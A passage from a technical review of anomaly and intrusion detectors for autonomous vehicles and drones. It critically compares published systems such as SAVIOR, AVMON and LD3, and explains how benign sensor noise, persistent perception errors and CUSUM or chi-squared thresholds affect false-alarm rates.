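SAVIOR keeps the nonlinear equations. It fits their parameters, such as a drone's mass and thrust, to recordings of normal runs by minimizing the squared prediction error. While the vehicle is moving, an extended Kalman filter makes the predictions, using a linear approximation of the equations that it recalculates around the current estimate at every step. SAVIOR then feeds the residuals to CUSUM, which accumulates them over time.

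Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on an Intel drone, in a drone simulator and on a small car built on a radio-controlled chassis. They falsified satellite-positioning and gyroscope readings on the drone, and fed the car false camera images that shifted the line it was following by half a metre. In their examples, SAVIOR raised the alarm 0.2 seconds after the satellite attack began and 0.1 seconds after the camera attack began.

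On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false positive rate below 2%. Quinonez and colleagues also built their own version of Choi and colleagues' method, which had a false positive rate of about 40% when set to detect nearly all attacks. They don't say whether these rates count individual readings or whole flights. They give two reasons for the gap. The older method's linear model makes larger errors, so it needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. Their version of the method also starts again from zero every three seconds, which discards the evidence of a weak attack before it has built up. The 40% figure depends on how they rebuilt the method, and a window other than three seconds might have lowered it.

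### SAVIOR on full-size cars

SAVIOR did much worse on recordings of real road traffic, where it was only slightly better than random guessing. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, ran it on four drives from a public dataset, two on local roads and two on highways, with average speeds from 9.5 to 26.3 metres per second. The attacks falsified satellite signals to push the car sideways out of its lane.

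Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a car's motion is harder to predict than a drone's or a small rover's because it depends on tyre friction, air resistance and the sideways tilt of the road. On the local drive with many turns, the bicycle model's position was wrong by an average of 1.08 metres within one second, an error large enough to hide the 0.40-metre residual in the example above. Second, an attack on a car can be much smaller. An attack on a drone may aim to move it by about 50 metres, whereas a car on a narrow city road can leave its lane after drifting less than half a metre.

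The recordings didn't include steering and throttle commands, so the researchers had to reconstruct them by replaying the drives through Apollo. The reconstruction is unlikely to be the main reason SAVIOR performed badly. When the researchers repeated the test on another dataset that contained the original commands, with a more aggressive satellite attack, SAVIOR still did about as badly as it had on one of the highway drives.

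### AVMON and the cost of model error

Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues designed *AVMON* (2024) to reduce the model's errors directly. They observe that a less accurate model requires a looser threshold, which lets an attacker do more without being detected. They keep the extended Kalman filter and add two corrections to its predictions.

The first correction improves the filter's settings for how noisy the model and the sensors are. An optimisation program tries many combinations on recorded data and keeps the ones that predict best. The second is a neural network that learns what the filter usually gets wrong, for example in sharp turns. AVMON subtracts the network's estimate of that error, so its final residual is

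residual = sensor reading − filter's prediction − network's estimate of the filter's error

The table shows the position errors that Abdo and colleagues measured on two tracks.

| Version | Looping track: average error | Looping track: largest error | Straight track: average error | Straight track: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| With optimised settings | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m | 0.08 m |
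| With the neural network too | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m | 0.05 m |

If a detector judges each moment separately and must never raise a false alarm on the looping track, using the filter alone requires a threshold above 8.92 metres. An attacker could then move the reported position across several lanes without raising an alarm. With both corrections, the threshold can be just above 0.49 metres. On the straight track, all three versions would work.

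AVMON's last component is a change detector, which follows the residuals over time and gives more weight to recent ones. The test attacks included false satellite positions, false wheel speeds, replayed camera images and altered settings in the steering controller. On a ground vehicle, AVMON detected false satellite positions offset by less than 1 metre, while SAVIOR detected only those offset by more than 5 metres. On a four-rotor drone, AVMON detected close to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1%, while SAVIOR's false positive rate was above 30% when it detected as many.

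SAVIOR's designers had reported less than 2%. The difference could come from the routes, the size of the attacks or how carefully each team tuned the method. In both papers, the designers of the newer system also set up the older system it beat. A builder can't assume that any of these rates will hold for another vehicle.

AVMON also hasn't solved the problem that Shen and colleagues found on full-size cars. Abdo and colleagues tested it on a small radio-controlled car, a simulated car and a drone controller connected to a simulator. Even there, the largest error on the looping track was 0.49 metres, about enough to take a car out of a narrow lane. They acknowledge that the network may become less accurate in conditions missing from its training data. Because the network takes sensor readings as input, a falsified reading could change both its correction and the residual.

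### A classifier trained on the car's behaviour

*An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Abrar and Hariri, 2023) uses physics more loosely. Its version of the bicycle model includes tyre forces, the car's mass and its resistance to turning, but the model is used mainly to decide what to record, and a classifier does the detecting. The recorded quantities include speed, steering angle, throttle, turning rate and the measured distance to an obstacle.

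The test vehicle was a QCar, a model car 39 centimetres long. The researchers blinded its depth camera with a laser while it drove and braked for obstacles. They collected 45,001 normal samples and 43,975 attack samples, and trained seven kinds of classifier on both. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best.

The paper's most prominent result is a 3.98% false positive rate with no missed attacks, measured on a single test set of 3,893 normal and 13,902 attack samples. This test set doesn't match the paper's description of its method, which splits the data into five parts with the same balance of normal and attack samples. Each part would then have about 9,000 normal samples.

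The averages over all five parts are much worse. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.801, and the true positive rate, the share of attack samples detected, was 0.894. With the sample counts, these figures imply about 9,800 false alarms, or 22% of normal samples, and about 4,700 missed attack samples. The averages are the safer guide because they cover the whole dataset.

Tsai and colleagues repeat both sets of figures in their 2026 chapter and note that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour can increase both false alarms and missed attacks. Their new experiments test tampering with the perception software, so they don't show how well the motion-based detector works. Like AD², the classifier was trained on examples of the attack it is tested on. A different attack, or a camera blinded by low sun, might affect the car's behaviour in ways the classifier hasn't been trained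 to classify.

### Checking the car's position against lane lines

Another option is to compare two independent measurements of the same thing instead of using the motion model. A self-driving car normally works out its position by fusing data from satellite signals, lidar and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Fusion makes satellite spoofing harder, but an attack called FusionRipper can still succeed. It relies on moments when noise in the other sensors gives the false satellite signal more influence, and the attacker can't predict these moments.

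Shen and colleagues designed a defence called LD3, which compares the fused position with the lane lines that a camera detects. It converts both into a distance from the centre of the lane. For the camera, this is

distance to the left of centre = lane width / 2 − distance to the left line

Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the camera measures 1.35 metres to the left line. The car is then 0.40 metres left of centre. If the fused position puts it in the centre, the two disagree by 0.40 metres. A successful attack tends to produce this kind of disagreement, because the controller steers until the false position is centred, which moves the real car off centre.

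The comparison works only if the two measurements fail independently. To check whether lidar positioning depends on lane lines, Shen and colleagues erased the lines from lidar data and, in a second test, moved them half a lane sideways. The average error of Apollo's lidar positioning stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 centimetres, so it hardly uses the lines.

Detected lane lines are noisy too. Where a lane splits, for example, the camera may lose one line or pick up the wrong one. LD3 therefore takes the lane's width from the car's map and measures from whichever line is nearer. During normal driving, the two positions always differed by less than 0.6 metres. The researchers set CUSUM to ignore differences up to that level and to raise an alarm once the excess adds up to more than 0.1 metres.

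LD3 switches off where there are no lane lines, such as at junctions. Shen and colleagues looked at 1,813 starting points for the attack and found that only 15 (0.8%) led to a successful attack in such places. This low rate is reassuring only if attackers can't choose when the attack succeeds, because those who could would wait for a junction.

#### What the perfect score establishes

LD3 detected all 562 attack traces from the four drives and raised no false alarms on normal driving. Without LD3, the attack succeeded in at least 98% of the traces from each drive. The traces include 170 with snow on the road and 182 around sunset.

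The researchers tested LD3 at night on a separate drive of about 25 kilometres, recorded at around 11 p.m. They divided the drive into 98 segments and tested each with and without an attack. LD3 again made no mistakes. However, they used the most aggressive attack from an earlier study, which moved the car's position by two metres in ten seconds. A slower attack at night, heavy rain and worn lane markings would be harder tests.

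Seeing no errors in a test sets an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. For the 98 normal segments at night, the limit is about 3% of segments. Similarly, 25 kilometres without a false alarm can't rule out one every 8 kilometres or so. That rate would be unacceptable because LD3 responds to an alarm by stopping the car in its lane.

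For the 562 attacks, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the miss rate. But the trials weren't independent. The researchers started attacks at successive moments in the same four drives, so many traces share the same road, weather and lane markings. If every attack on a given drive succeeded or failed together, there would be only four independent trials, and the limit would be 53%. The effective sample size is between 4 and 562. The researchers also chose the CUSUM settings that worked best on these same traces, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

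The traces probably also made the attacks easier to detect. They came from normal drives, so the researchers had to simulate the car's response by leaving the attack's error in the fused position and moving the lane reading by the same amount in the opposite direction. In one example, LD3 raised the alarm at a deviation of 0.36 metres, so the disagreement would have been about 0.72 metres. If the controller had already brought the false position back to the centre, the same deviation would have produced only half as much disagreement, and the alarm would have come later.

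The simulator tests avoid this problem because the simulated car responded to the false position. LD3 detected the attack in all ten runs of each of four scenarios, and the car's largest deviation averaged between 0.43 and 0.69 metres, which kept it within its lane. A parking lot test with a car-sized research vehicle at 2 and 4 metres per second also succeeded. But the software took the lane lines from the map and the vehicle's true position, so the test did not cover errors in lane detection.

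#### Staying below LD3's threshold

Shen and colleagues also calculated how far an attack could move the car without raising an alarm. They assumed an attacker who knows LD3's settings and can control the fused position precisely and instantly, which is more than any known attack can do. If the lane detector is exactly right, the limit is 0.7 metres, just enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker waits until the lane detector errs in a direction that helps the attack, the limit rises to between 0.82 and 0.99 metres with an average error and between 1.06 and 1.29 metres with a rare large one, depending on the drive.

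The researchers consider this a success because FusionRipper needs a deviation of 1.3 metres to reach its goal on local roads. That standard is too lenient for narrow streets, where they themselves say a deviation of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane. A builder should compare the limit with the actual space on each side of the car, which the map can supply.

An attacker who falsifies the lane lines and the fused position together could bypass LD3. Shen and colleagues regard this as very difficult, because the known attacks on lane detection use patterns fixed to the road and the attacker can't predict where FusionRipper will take effect. A more controllable attack on the fused position would remove this difficulty.

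### When the car responds correctly to a false object

All these detectors have trouble with an attack that changes what the car perceives. Suppose an attacker makes the car perceive a stopped vehicle that isn't there. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the planner commands it to brake at 6 metres per second squared. Half a second later, the motion model's predicted speed and the speed sensor's reading are both 12 metres per second. The residual is zero because the car braked exactly as commanded. LD3 doesn't detect the attack either, since the car is still in its lane and its position estimate is correct.

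The same happens when an attack hides a pedestrian. The planner has no detected pedestrian to slow down for, so it wrongly commands a steady speed, and the car follows that command.

A motion model can detect false perception only if it predicts some of what the car perceives. SAVIOR's small car detected the false camera images because its model predicted the distance to the painted line, which doesn't normally jump suddenly by half a metre. Abrar and Hariri's classifier may benefit in a similar way from the measured distance to an obstacle. When a car approaches a parked vehicle at 15 metres per second, the gap should shrink by 1.5 metres every tenth of a second, and a blinded depth camera is likely to break that pattern. But a false vehicle that moves plausibly would fit the pattern, so the builder needs the checks on objects and images to detect it.

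Motion-based signals are still useful because they reveal attacks that those checks miss. If someone tampers with the signal to the brakes, every object in the camera image may be genuine, and the first sign of trouble is that the car doesn't slow down as commanded.

### Natural disturbances that resemble an attack

The bicycle model assumes a flat road, tyres that grip and a car that accelerates exactly as commanded. Ordinary driving breaks all of these assumptions. On a 5% climb, gravity reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.5 metres per second squared. If the throttle stays the same, after two seconds the car is 1 metre per second slower than a flat-road model predicts, a gap that a falsified speed reading could also produce. Load has a similar effect. A car that weighs 1,600 kilograms empty and carries 400 kilograms of passengers and luggage gets only 80% of the expected acceleration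 from the same engine force.

Wind caused false alarms in Quinonez and colleagues' drone simulations. The drone's controller worked to counteract a gust, but the model didn't include wind, so it didn't predict the resulting movement. Adding wind measurements to the model prevented the false alarms. AVMON can instead learn some effects of weather from its training data, and in simulated wind and rain it had a much lower false positive rate than SAVIOR. Both remedies allow a tighter threshold, but an added wind sensor could itself fail, and AVMON depends on having trained in similar weather.

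| Disturbance | Effect | An attack that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Slope or tilted road | Gravity changes the car's speed or pulls it sideways | A false speed or position reading |
| Wind | A gust pushes the car, and the controller steers against it | A tampered steering signal |
| Heavy load | The car speeds up and slows down less than expected | A tampered throttle or brake signal |
| Tyre slip | The wheels turn faster or slower than the road passes, and the car turns less than the steering suggests | A false wheel-speed or gyroscope reading |
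| Loss or reflection of satellite signals | The reported position stops updating or jumps | Satellite spoofing |

Slopes, wind and load change the car's actual motion, so the wheel sensors, satellite receiver and inertial sensors should still roughly agree with each other even when the model's prediction is wrong. An attack on one sensor usually makes it disagree with the others, so comparing the sensors can distinguish many attacks from these natural effects. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker has tampered with the brakes or steering, because that also changes the car's actual motion.

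Tyre slip and satellite problems are harder to separate from an attack, because they also make one sensor disagree with the rest. When a wheel spins on ice, the wheel-speed reading is too high even without an attack. When a car leaves a tunnel, its satellite position may jump by several metres as the signal returns. The detector can use a map to locate tunnels and allow a larger residual for a few seconds at each exit. The builder should keep that allowance short, because an attacker can also look up where the tunnels are.

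## Measuring how sensors and detectors fail without an attacker

To make a detector tolerate the jump in satellite-derived position at a tunnel exit, its builder needs to know how large that jump normally is. The same applies to every other anomaly signal. These values come from a benign record, a set of attack-free drives with established true positions for the surrounding objects. The benign noise is the difference between those positions and the car's own output. Any error in the record carries over into the detector's threshold.

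### What to measure

For a hidden pedestrian, the most useful measure is the length of each run of consecutive misses. A tracker keeps an object through short gaps and drops it after a long one, so an average miss rate isn't enough. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the fourteen misses were scattered over a minute, the tracker would keep the vehicle. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, accordingly reports the longest run of misses for each target.

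The builder should also measure how far each box is from the object's true position. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) gives about one metre, half the width of a lane, as an error that typically leads to a safety violation. It also notes that a large position error can count as a missed object plus a false one, depending on how the software pairs boxes with objects. The builder therefore has to settle on a pairing rule before counting errors.

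Checking an object's class requires measuring how often the class changes within one track and how long the wrong class lasts. Comparing the camera with the lidar requires measuring how far apart they place the same object, and how often and for how long only one of them reports it.

Sensor and detector errors vary with the circumstances. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes perception errors by their pattern over time, the zone around the car, and conditions such as light and fog. A distant object covers fewer pixels and returns fewer lidar points, and an object is easier to locate where several sensors overlap than where only one reaches. Large objects stay visible for longer, and dark surfaces absorb laser light. The builder should therefore keep separate figures for each object type, distance,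 light level and weather type.

### Ten minutes of simulated driving

Jha and colleagues published an early study of such failures in 2020, to show that their attack could pass for ordinary noise. They manually drove a car around a simulated San Francisco for ten minutes and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on the images. At the simulator's 15 frames per second, that is about 9,000 frames per camera. They counted an object as misdetected if the intersection over union (IoU) between its detected box and the true one was below 60%.

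The lengths of misdetection runs followed an exponential distribution for both pedestrians and vehicles, so a run that has already lasted ten frames is no more likely to end in the next frame than one that has just begun. If the mean is 3 frames, for example, about 1% of runs last longer than 14 frames.

Jha and colleagues also measured the distance between the centres of the reported and true boxes, divided by the size of the true box. These errors followed a Gaussian distribution. Dividing by size makes near and distant objects comparable, but the result does not give the error in metres. An error of a tenth of the box's width is 5 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide and 18 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide.

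The figures depend on how misdetections and position errors are defined. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and sits 11 pixels to the side of the true one, the IoU is 0.57 and the frame counts as a misdetection. A tracker that accepts matches with an IoU above 0.3 would still use that box, so in some runs of misdetections the tracker may never have lost the pedestrian. The position errors include only boxes that overlap the true one, so their distribution leaves out the worst failures. A builder can avoid both problems by storing the IoU and the position error for every frame and applying cut-offs later.

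A sample this short gives little information about the longest runs, which matter most for setting a threshold. If it contained 200 runs for pedestrians, only about two would be above the 99th percentile, the length that 99% of runs don't exceed. The chance that all 200 were shorter than the true 99th percentile would be 13% (0.99^200).

Fitting a curve doesn't solve this, because it may have the wrong shape where there are no data. Suppose 98% of runs are brief flickers that average 3 frames, and 2% come from people partly hidden by parked cars and average 30 frames. The overall mean is 3.54 frames. An exponential distribution with that mean predicts that 0.02% of runs exceed 30 frames, while the true share is 0.74%, about 35 times as high. A sample of 200 runs would contain none longer than 30 frames about 23% of the time, and the exponential could then look like a good fit.

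YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and a threshold for a current car should not be based on its numbers or on the simulator's clean images. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) later used Apollo's software to fit error models to nuScenes data, which was recorded on real roads, and compared a camera, a lidar and the two combined. They argue that long intervals of misdetection can be a greater safety concern than sporadic misdetections, a difference that standard accuracy scores don't capture. A builder can apply the same method to the car's own object detector, and should report the number of separate runs and drives along with the fitted curve.

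### Errors that persist

Whatever makes an object detector miss a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The pedestrian may still be behind a parked car, in low sun or in an unusual costume. Many calculations nevertheless treat errors in successive frames as independent.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how much this matters with an example from KITTI, a dataset recorded on real roads. A lidar-based object detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three frames and then found it again. The likely causes were the car's distance and its black surface. Before the gap, the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed. If the detector misses a real car in 5% of frames and every miss is independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The probability that the car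 still exists is then

(0.000125 × 0.999) / (0.000125 × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

Motro and Ghosh then assume that an object can become undetectable and stay so for a while. They keep the long-run share of detectable objects at 95% and let the state change with a half-life of one frame. The probability that the car exists becomes 0.875. This implies that a real car has about a 1 in 140 chance of being missed three times in a row, 56 times the chance if misses were independent. An intrusion detector that assumed independence would treat three misses of an ordinary black car as very strong evidence of an attack.

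The effect on false alarms grows with the length of the gap. Suppose an object detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames, at ten frames per second, and the intrusion detector raises an alarm after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the number of false alarms per frame is

0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0000003

The first two factors give the chance that a run starts in a given frame, and the last gives the chance that it continues for four more. This amounts to one false alarm in 94 hours of watching pedestrians. Now suppose the same 5% of misses come in runs that average four frames, so that each run has a 75% chance of continuing into the next frame. The rate becomes

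(0.05 / 4) × 0.75⁴ = 0.004

That is 142 false alarms an hour. Both cases have the same miss rate, so a builder who measured only that rate couldn't tell them apart.

Piazzoni and colleagues produced persistent gaps in their 2020 simulations by switching each object between detected and undetected with a two-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. One setting controls the share of time in each state, and another controls the average time before a switch, which they varied up to ten seconds. With a single chain, the lengths of time an object stays detected or undetected follow a roughly exponential distribution, so a simulation builder needs different settings for different conditions to represent both flickers and long occlusions.

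Persistence also undermines a common way of cleaning up a residual. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, assume that sensor noise is Gaussian, averages zero and changes much faster than most attacks. They pass the residual through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes and keeps slow ones. For independent noise, the filter reduces the variance to approximately

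(time between samples × cut-off frequency) / (2√2)

of its original value. With samples 0.1 seconds apart and a cut-off of 1 radian per second, the variance falls to 3.5%, so a threshold could be about five times tighter. But a natural error that lasts much longer than a second passes through the filter almost unchanged. It would reach the tightened threshold at about a fifth of the size that the unfiltered detector tolerated. Before tightening anything, the builder should run the filter on the benign record and measure how much the noise really shrinks.

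### Two sensors in the same rain

A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose heavy rain takes up 5% of driving time, and the camera and the lidar each miss half of all pedestrians in heavy rain and 2% in other weather. Each sensor misses 4.4% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 0.19% chance that both miss the same pedestrian. But if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the actual chance is 1.29%, almost seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the rain.

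A check that compares the two sensors misses these cases, since both report an empty road. A detector that treats an object's disappearance from both sensors as a sign of an attack would raise false alarms almost seven times as often as its builder expected. In this example, measuring failures in rain separately solves the problem, because the failures are independent within each kind of weather.

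Possenti and colleagues note that fusion algorithms often assume that sensors fail independently. They consider this reasonable for some isolated conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar's distance measurements. The assumption works less well for software faults that delay the data before fusion, and for alignment errors that make two sensors disagree while each appears healthy by itself.

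Measuring conditions separately also requires the car to identify which condition it is in. Rain is fairly easy to recognise, but an unusual object may not be. A builder could try monitoring the network's internal activity and loosening the threshold when a natural failure seems likely. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor of this sort for three-dimensional object detection. Its best version caught half of the failures with a false alarm rate of 24%, and 90% of them with a rate of 64%. Using eight frames instead of one helped a little at high detection rates, and in one comparison at 95% detection, the false alarm rate fell from 83% to 77%. At such high detection rates, a threshold that loosened at every warning would be loose most of the time. An attacker could also try to trigger the warnings.

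### Natural faults that resemble attacks

The November 2026 taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues is a useful checklist of causes to look for in the record. It groups camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by origin. The table pairs one example from each category with an attack that could leave similar traces.

| Origin | Natural fault | Effect on the data | Similar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
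| Hardware | An ageing light detector in the lidar | Missing echoes and stray false points | Laser pulses that add or mask points |
| Environment | Light from other cars' lidars | Structured false points | Laser pulses that imitate an object |
| Calibration | A knock that shifts a sensor's mounting | Objects shift in a consistent direction | A false position offset |
| Software | A failed camera driver | The last good image repeats | Replayed camera images |
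| Combination | Heat that bends the radar's housing, plus radio reflections | Ghost objects that move with temperature | A false radar target |

How long a fault lasts can help identify it. A cracked lens leaves the same pattern in every frame, while packet loss comes and goes. Gradual misalignment is more dangerous for calibration, because the car continues to work as the sensors drift apart. If the builder keeps adding recent drives to the record, the drift comes to count as normal. An attacker who could introduce an offset equally slowly could make it count as normal too.

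Some causes are easy to rule out. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order for software faults, and comparing sensors with each other for calibration faults. The benign record should therefore include timestamps, frame numbers, temperatures and repair dates as well as bounding boxes. Without them, a builder who finds a two-second freeze in an old drive may never learn whether a device driver crashed or someone replayed the images.

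### Simulating what the record lacks

Some faults are too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit that adds them to real recordings. It contains 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Faults with a graded effect have four levels of severity. The toolkit applies a fault to a burst of consecutive frames and labels each one, so a builder can measure how long a detector takes to respond and check whether it mistakes the fault for an attack.

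Some routines use a physical formula. In the fog model, an echo from distance *r* keeps a fraction exp(−2σr) of its intensity, where σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, an echo from 30 metres away keeps about 10%. Most severity levels, however, are estimates that the researchers have not calibrated against damaged sensors. The researchers also devised the combined faults themselves, rather than recording which faults occur together in cars. The toolkit can test whether a detector confuses a frozen camera with an attack, but it can't show how often cameras freeze.

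Perception error models take a shortcut by skipping the sensors. Piazzoni and colleagues define one as a function that takes the true list of objects and returns the list that the car would perceive:

perceived objects = true objects + error

The simulator then doesn't have to render realistic images or laser echoes, but the result depends on how the model generates the error. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) includes misdetections and measurement noise, and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a bounded bias, which is an error of limited size that needn't average to zero.

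Simple error models can leave out the errors that matter most for intrusion detection. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that some earlier models don't generate false objects and can't reproduce errors that depend on the surroundings, such as two boxes for one car. When compared with the real errors of DETR3D, an object detector, a Gaussian model produced implausible velocities and didn't adapt to scenes such as a parking area. The paper's own model, which learns to generate errors from the whole scene, imitated DETR3D more closely. An intrusion detection threshold tuned on the Gaussian model would partly reflect errors that DETR3D doesn't make.

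#### Which errors cause collisions

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) study the consequences of perception errors, whatever their cause. They use "hallucination" for any false picture of the road that perception passes to the control software. Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals, through a stream of five vehicles with the right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 with one of six added errors. The odds of a collision were about 0.01 in the ordinary runs, and the table compares the odds in the runs with added errors to that baseline.

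| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to ordinary noise |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Objects appear rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| A nonexistent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Perception lags | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects vary widely within a type, which the averages don't show. A lag of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Rotating objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference between right and left to the layout of the junction, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

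Errors that could last for a whole run raised the odds to 3.86 times the baseline, compared with 2.34 times for errors that came and went. The first figure understates the danger of a lasting error because only about 18% of the runs it is based on contained one. The software decided at the start of each of these runs whether to add the error, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%.

The same design casts doubt on the results for distance. The car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the ordinary runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs that might contain a lasting error. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in every run that contained an error, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, since the odds of a collision were statistically indistinguishable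 from the baseline when errors had a probability of 1% or 5%.

These results help builders decide which errors to measure most carefully, starting with undetected vehicles. They can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because the researchers chose the probabilities to cover a wide range.

### How a benign record misleads

A large driving record can still have little data on the conditions that matter. Four object types, four distance bands, three light levels and four kinds of weather make 192 combinations, and a hundred hours of driving may include no distant cyclist at night in snow. The number of frames can also overstate coverage, because many may come from the same few drives, just as LD3's 562 attack traces came from only four. It is safer to count separate drives in each condition. Where there are too few, the builder should mark the noise as unknown rather than use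 a figure measured in clear weather.

The ground truth can also be wrong. If people label objects from the car's own camera and lidar data, they will also miss a pedestrian whom neither sensor captured, and the miss will go unrecorded. An independent view avoids this. In work that Piazzoni and colleagues review, Krajewski and colleagues used drones to establish true positions and compared them with what a lidar-based system perceived. Notes from test drivers are a poor substitute. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), drivers flag false objects more easily than missed ones because a false object often makes the car stop or swerve.

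Imprecise labels push the estimate the other way. If the object detector's position errors have a standard deviation of 4 pixels and the labels' errors have one of 3, the measured spread is √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels. The builder would overstate the noise by 25% and might set the threshold too loose. If two people label the same frames, the builder can estimate the labelling error and subtract its variance, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

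A record of "normal" driving might contain attacks that nobody noticed. If 2% of the runs of misdetections in the record are attacks, each longer than any natural run, the 99th percentile falls in the middle of the attacks' lengths, and a detector calibrated to it would accept half of them as normal. It is better to investigate the longest runs individually, and compare them with supervised drives in which outsiders could not interfere, than to remove every strange drive, which would also remove rare natural failures that the record should include. If failures cluster at one junction, it is worth inspecting, although low sun there could also explain them.

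Even an accurate record goes out of date when the object detector is updated. An update may shorten some runs of misdetections and lengthen others, and the old threshold no longer fits whether the noise rises or falls. A feature that fills gaps in detection can also create errors. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a method for recovering objects that YOLOv3 misses in some frames, using a camera that records changes in brightness. It notes that the method can turn a brief false detection into a continuous one.

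Sensors can also change during data collection. Possenti and colleagues use the Boreas dataset, whose radar received a firmware upgrade partway through the recordings. The upgrade changed the radar's range resolution from 6.0 to 4.4 centimetres and increased its maximum range from about 200 to 250 metres. A car 4.5 metres long would span about 76 steps of distance before the upgrade and 103 after it, so a limit based on the number of steps would correspond to a different length. The older recordings also contain no data on objects between 200 and 250 metres away.

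The builder should store the software and firmware versions with every drive. After an update to the object detector, the builder can rerun the stored images and lidar data through the new version to re-estimate its noise. After a firmware upgrade like the one in Boreas, the stored data no longer match the sensor's output, so the builder has to record new drives.

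## Setting the threshold and counting the false alarms

A benign record shows how much each anomaly signal varies when nobody is attacking the car. The builder then needs to decide how large a value should count towards an alarm, and whether a single such value is enough to raise one. Builders usually pick an acceptable false positive rate and calculate the threshold that produces it. This is straightforward for a rate of 5% or 1%. But a car makes tens of thousands of decisions an hour, so it needs a far lower rate, and at low rates a small error in estimating the noise can multiply the number of false alarms by thousands.

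### Judging one frame at a time

The simplest stateless test compares the size of the residual with a threshold. For the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the residual's expected spread was 0.20 metres. If the noise is Gaussian and averages zero, 1% of benign residuals lie more than 2.58 times that spread from zero. A threshold of 0.52 metres therefore gives a false positive rate of 1% per frame.

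A tracker usually measures several quantities at once. The chi-squared test combines their residuals into a single number, which Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write as

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each residual and how much each pair varies together. If the residuals are uncorrelated, z is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance. Suppose the pedestrian's measured position is off by 0.40 metres across the road and 0.30 metres along it, and the standard deviations are normally 0.20 and 0.30 metres. Then z = (0.40/0.20)² + (0.30/0.30)² = 5.

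With Gaussian noise, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals m, the number of measured quantities. The threshold for a false alarm rate A is

threshold = 2 P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized lower incomplete gamma function, which statistical software provides. For two quantities this reduces to −2 ln A, which is 5.99 for a rate of 5% and 9.21 for 1%. The frame with z = 5 raises no alarm at either setting.

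### Adding up evidence over time

A stateless test has no memory. If an attack holds z at 6 in every frame, it never crosses the threshold of 9.21, even though benign values average only 2. CUSUM catches this because it accumulates the excess:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − b)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold τ, then resets the sum to zero. The allowance b has to be larger than m, or benign noise alone will push the sum up until it causes an alarm. If b is only slightly above m, the test is very sensitive, including to small errors in the builder's estimate of the noise, but if b is large, the test misses weak attacks.

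No simple formula gives τ, so Murguia and Ruths find it numerically. They divide the range from 0 to τ into small steps and use the chi-squared distribution to calculate the chance of moving from each step to every other step, or past τ. This makes the sum a Markov chain, and standard matrix algebra then gives the average number of frames before a false alarm, called the average run length. The false alarm rate is 1 divided by that length. If the rate is too high or too low, they adjust τ and repeat.

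For two quantities and an allowance of 4, a τ of about 5.8 gives one false alarm per 100 frames on average, the same rate as a chi-squared threshold of 9.21. The attack that holds z at 6 adds 2 to the sum in each frame, so it triggers an alarm in its third frame.

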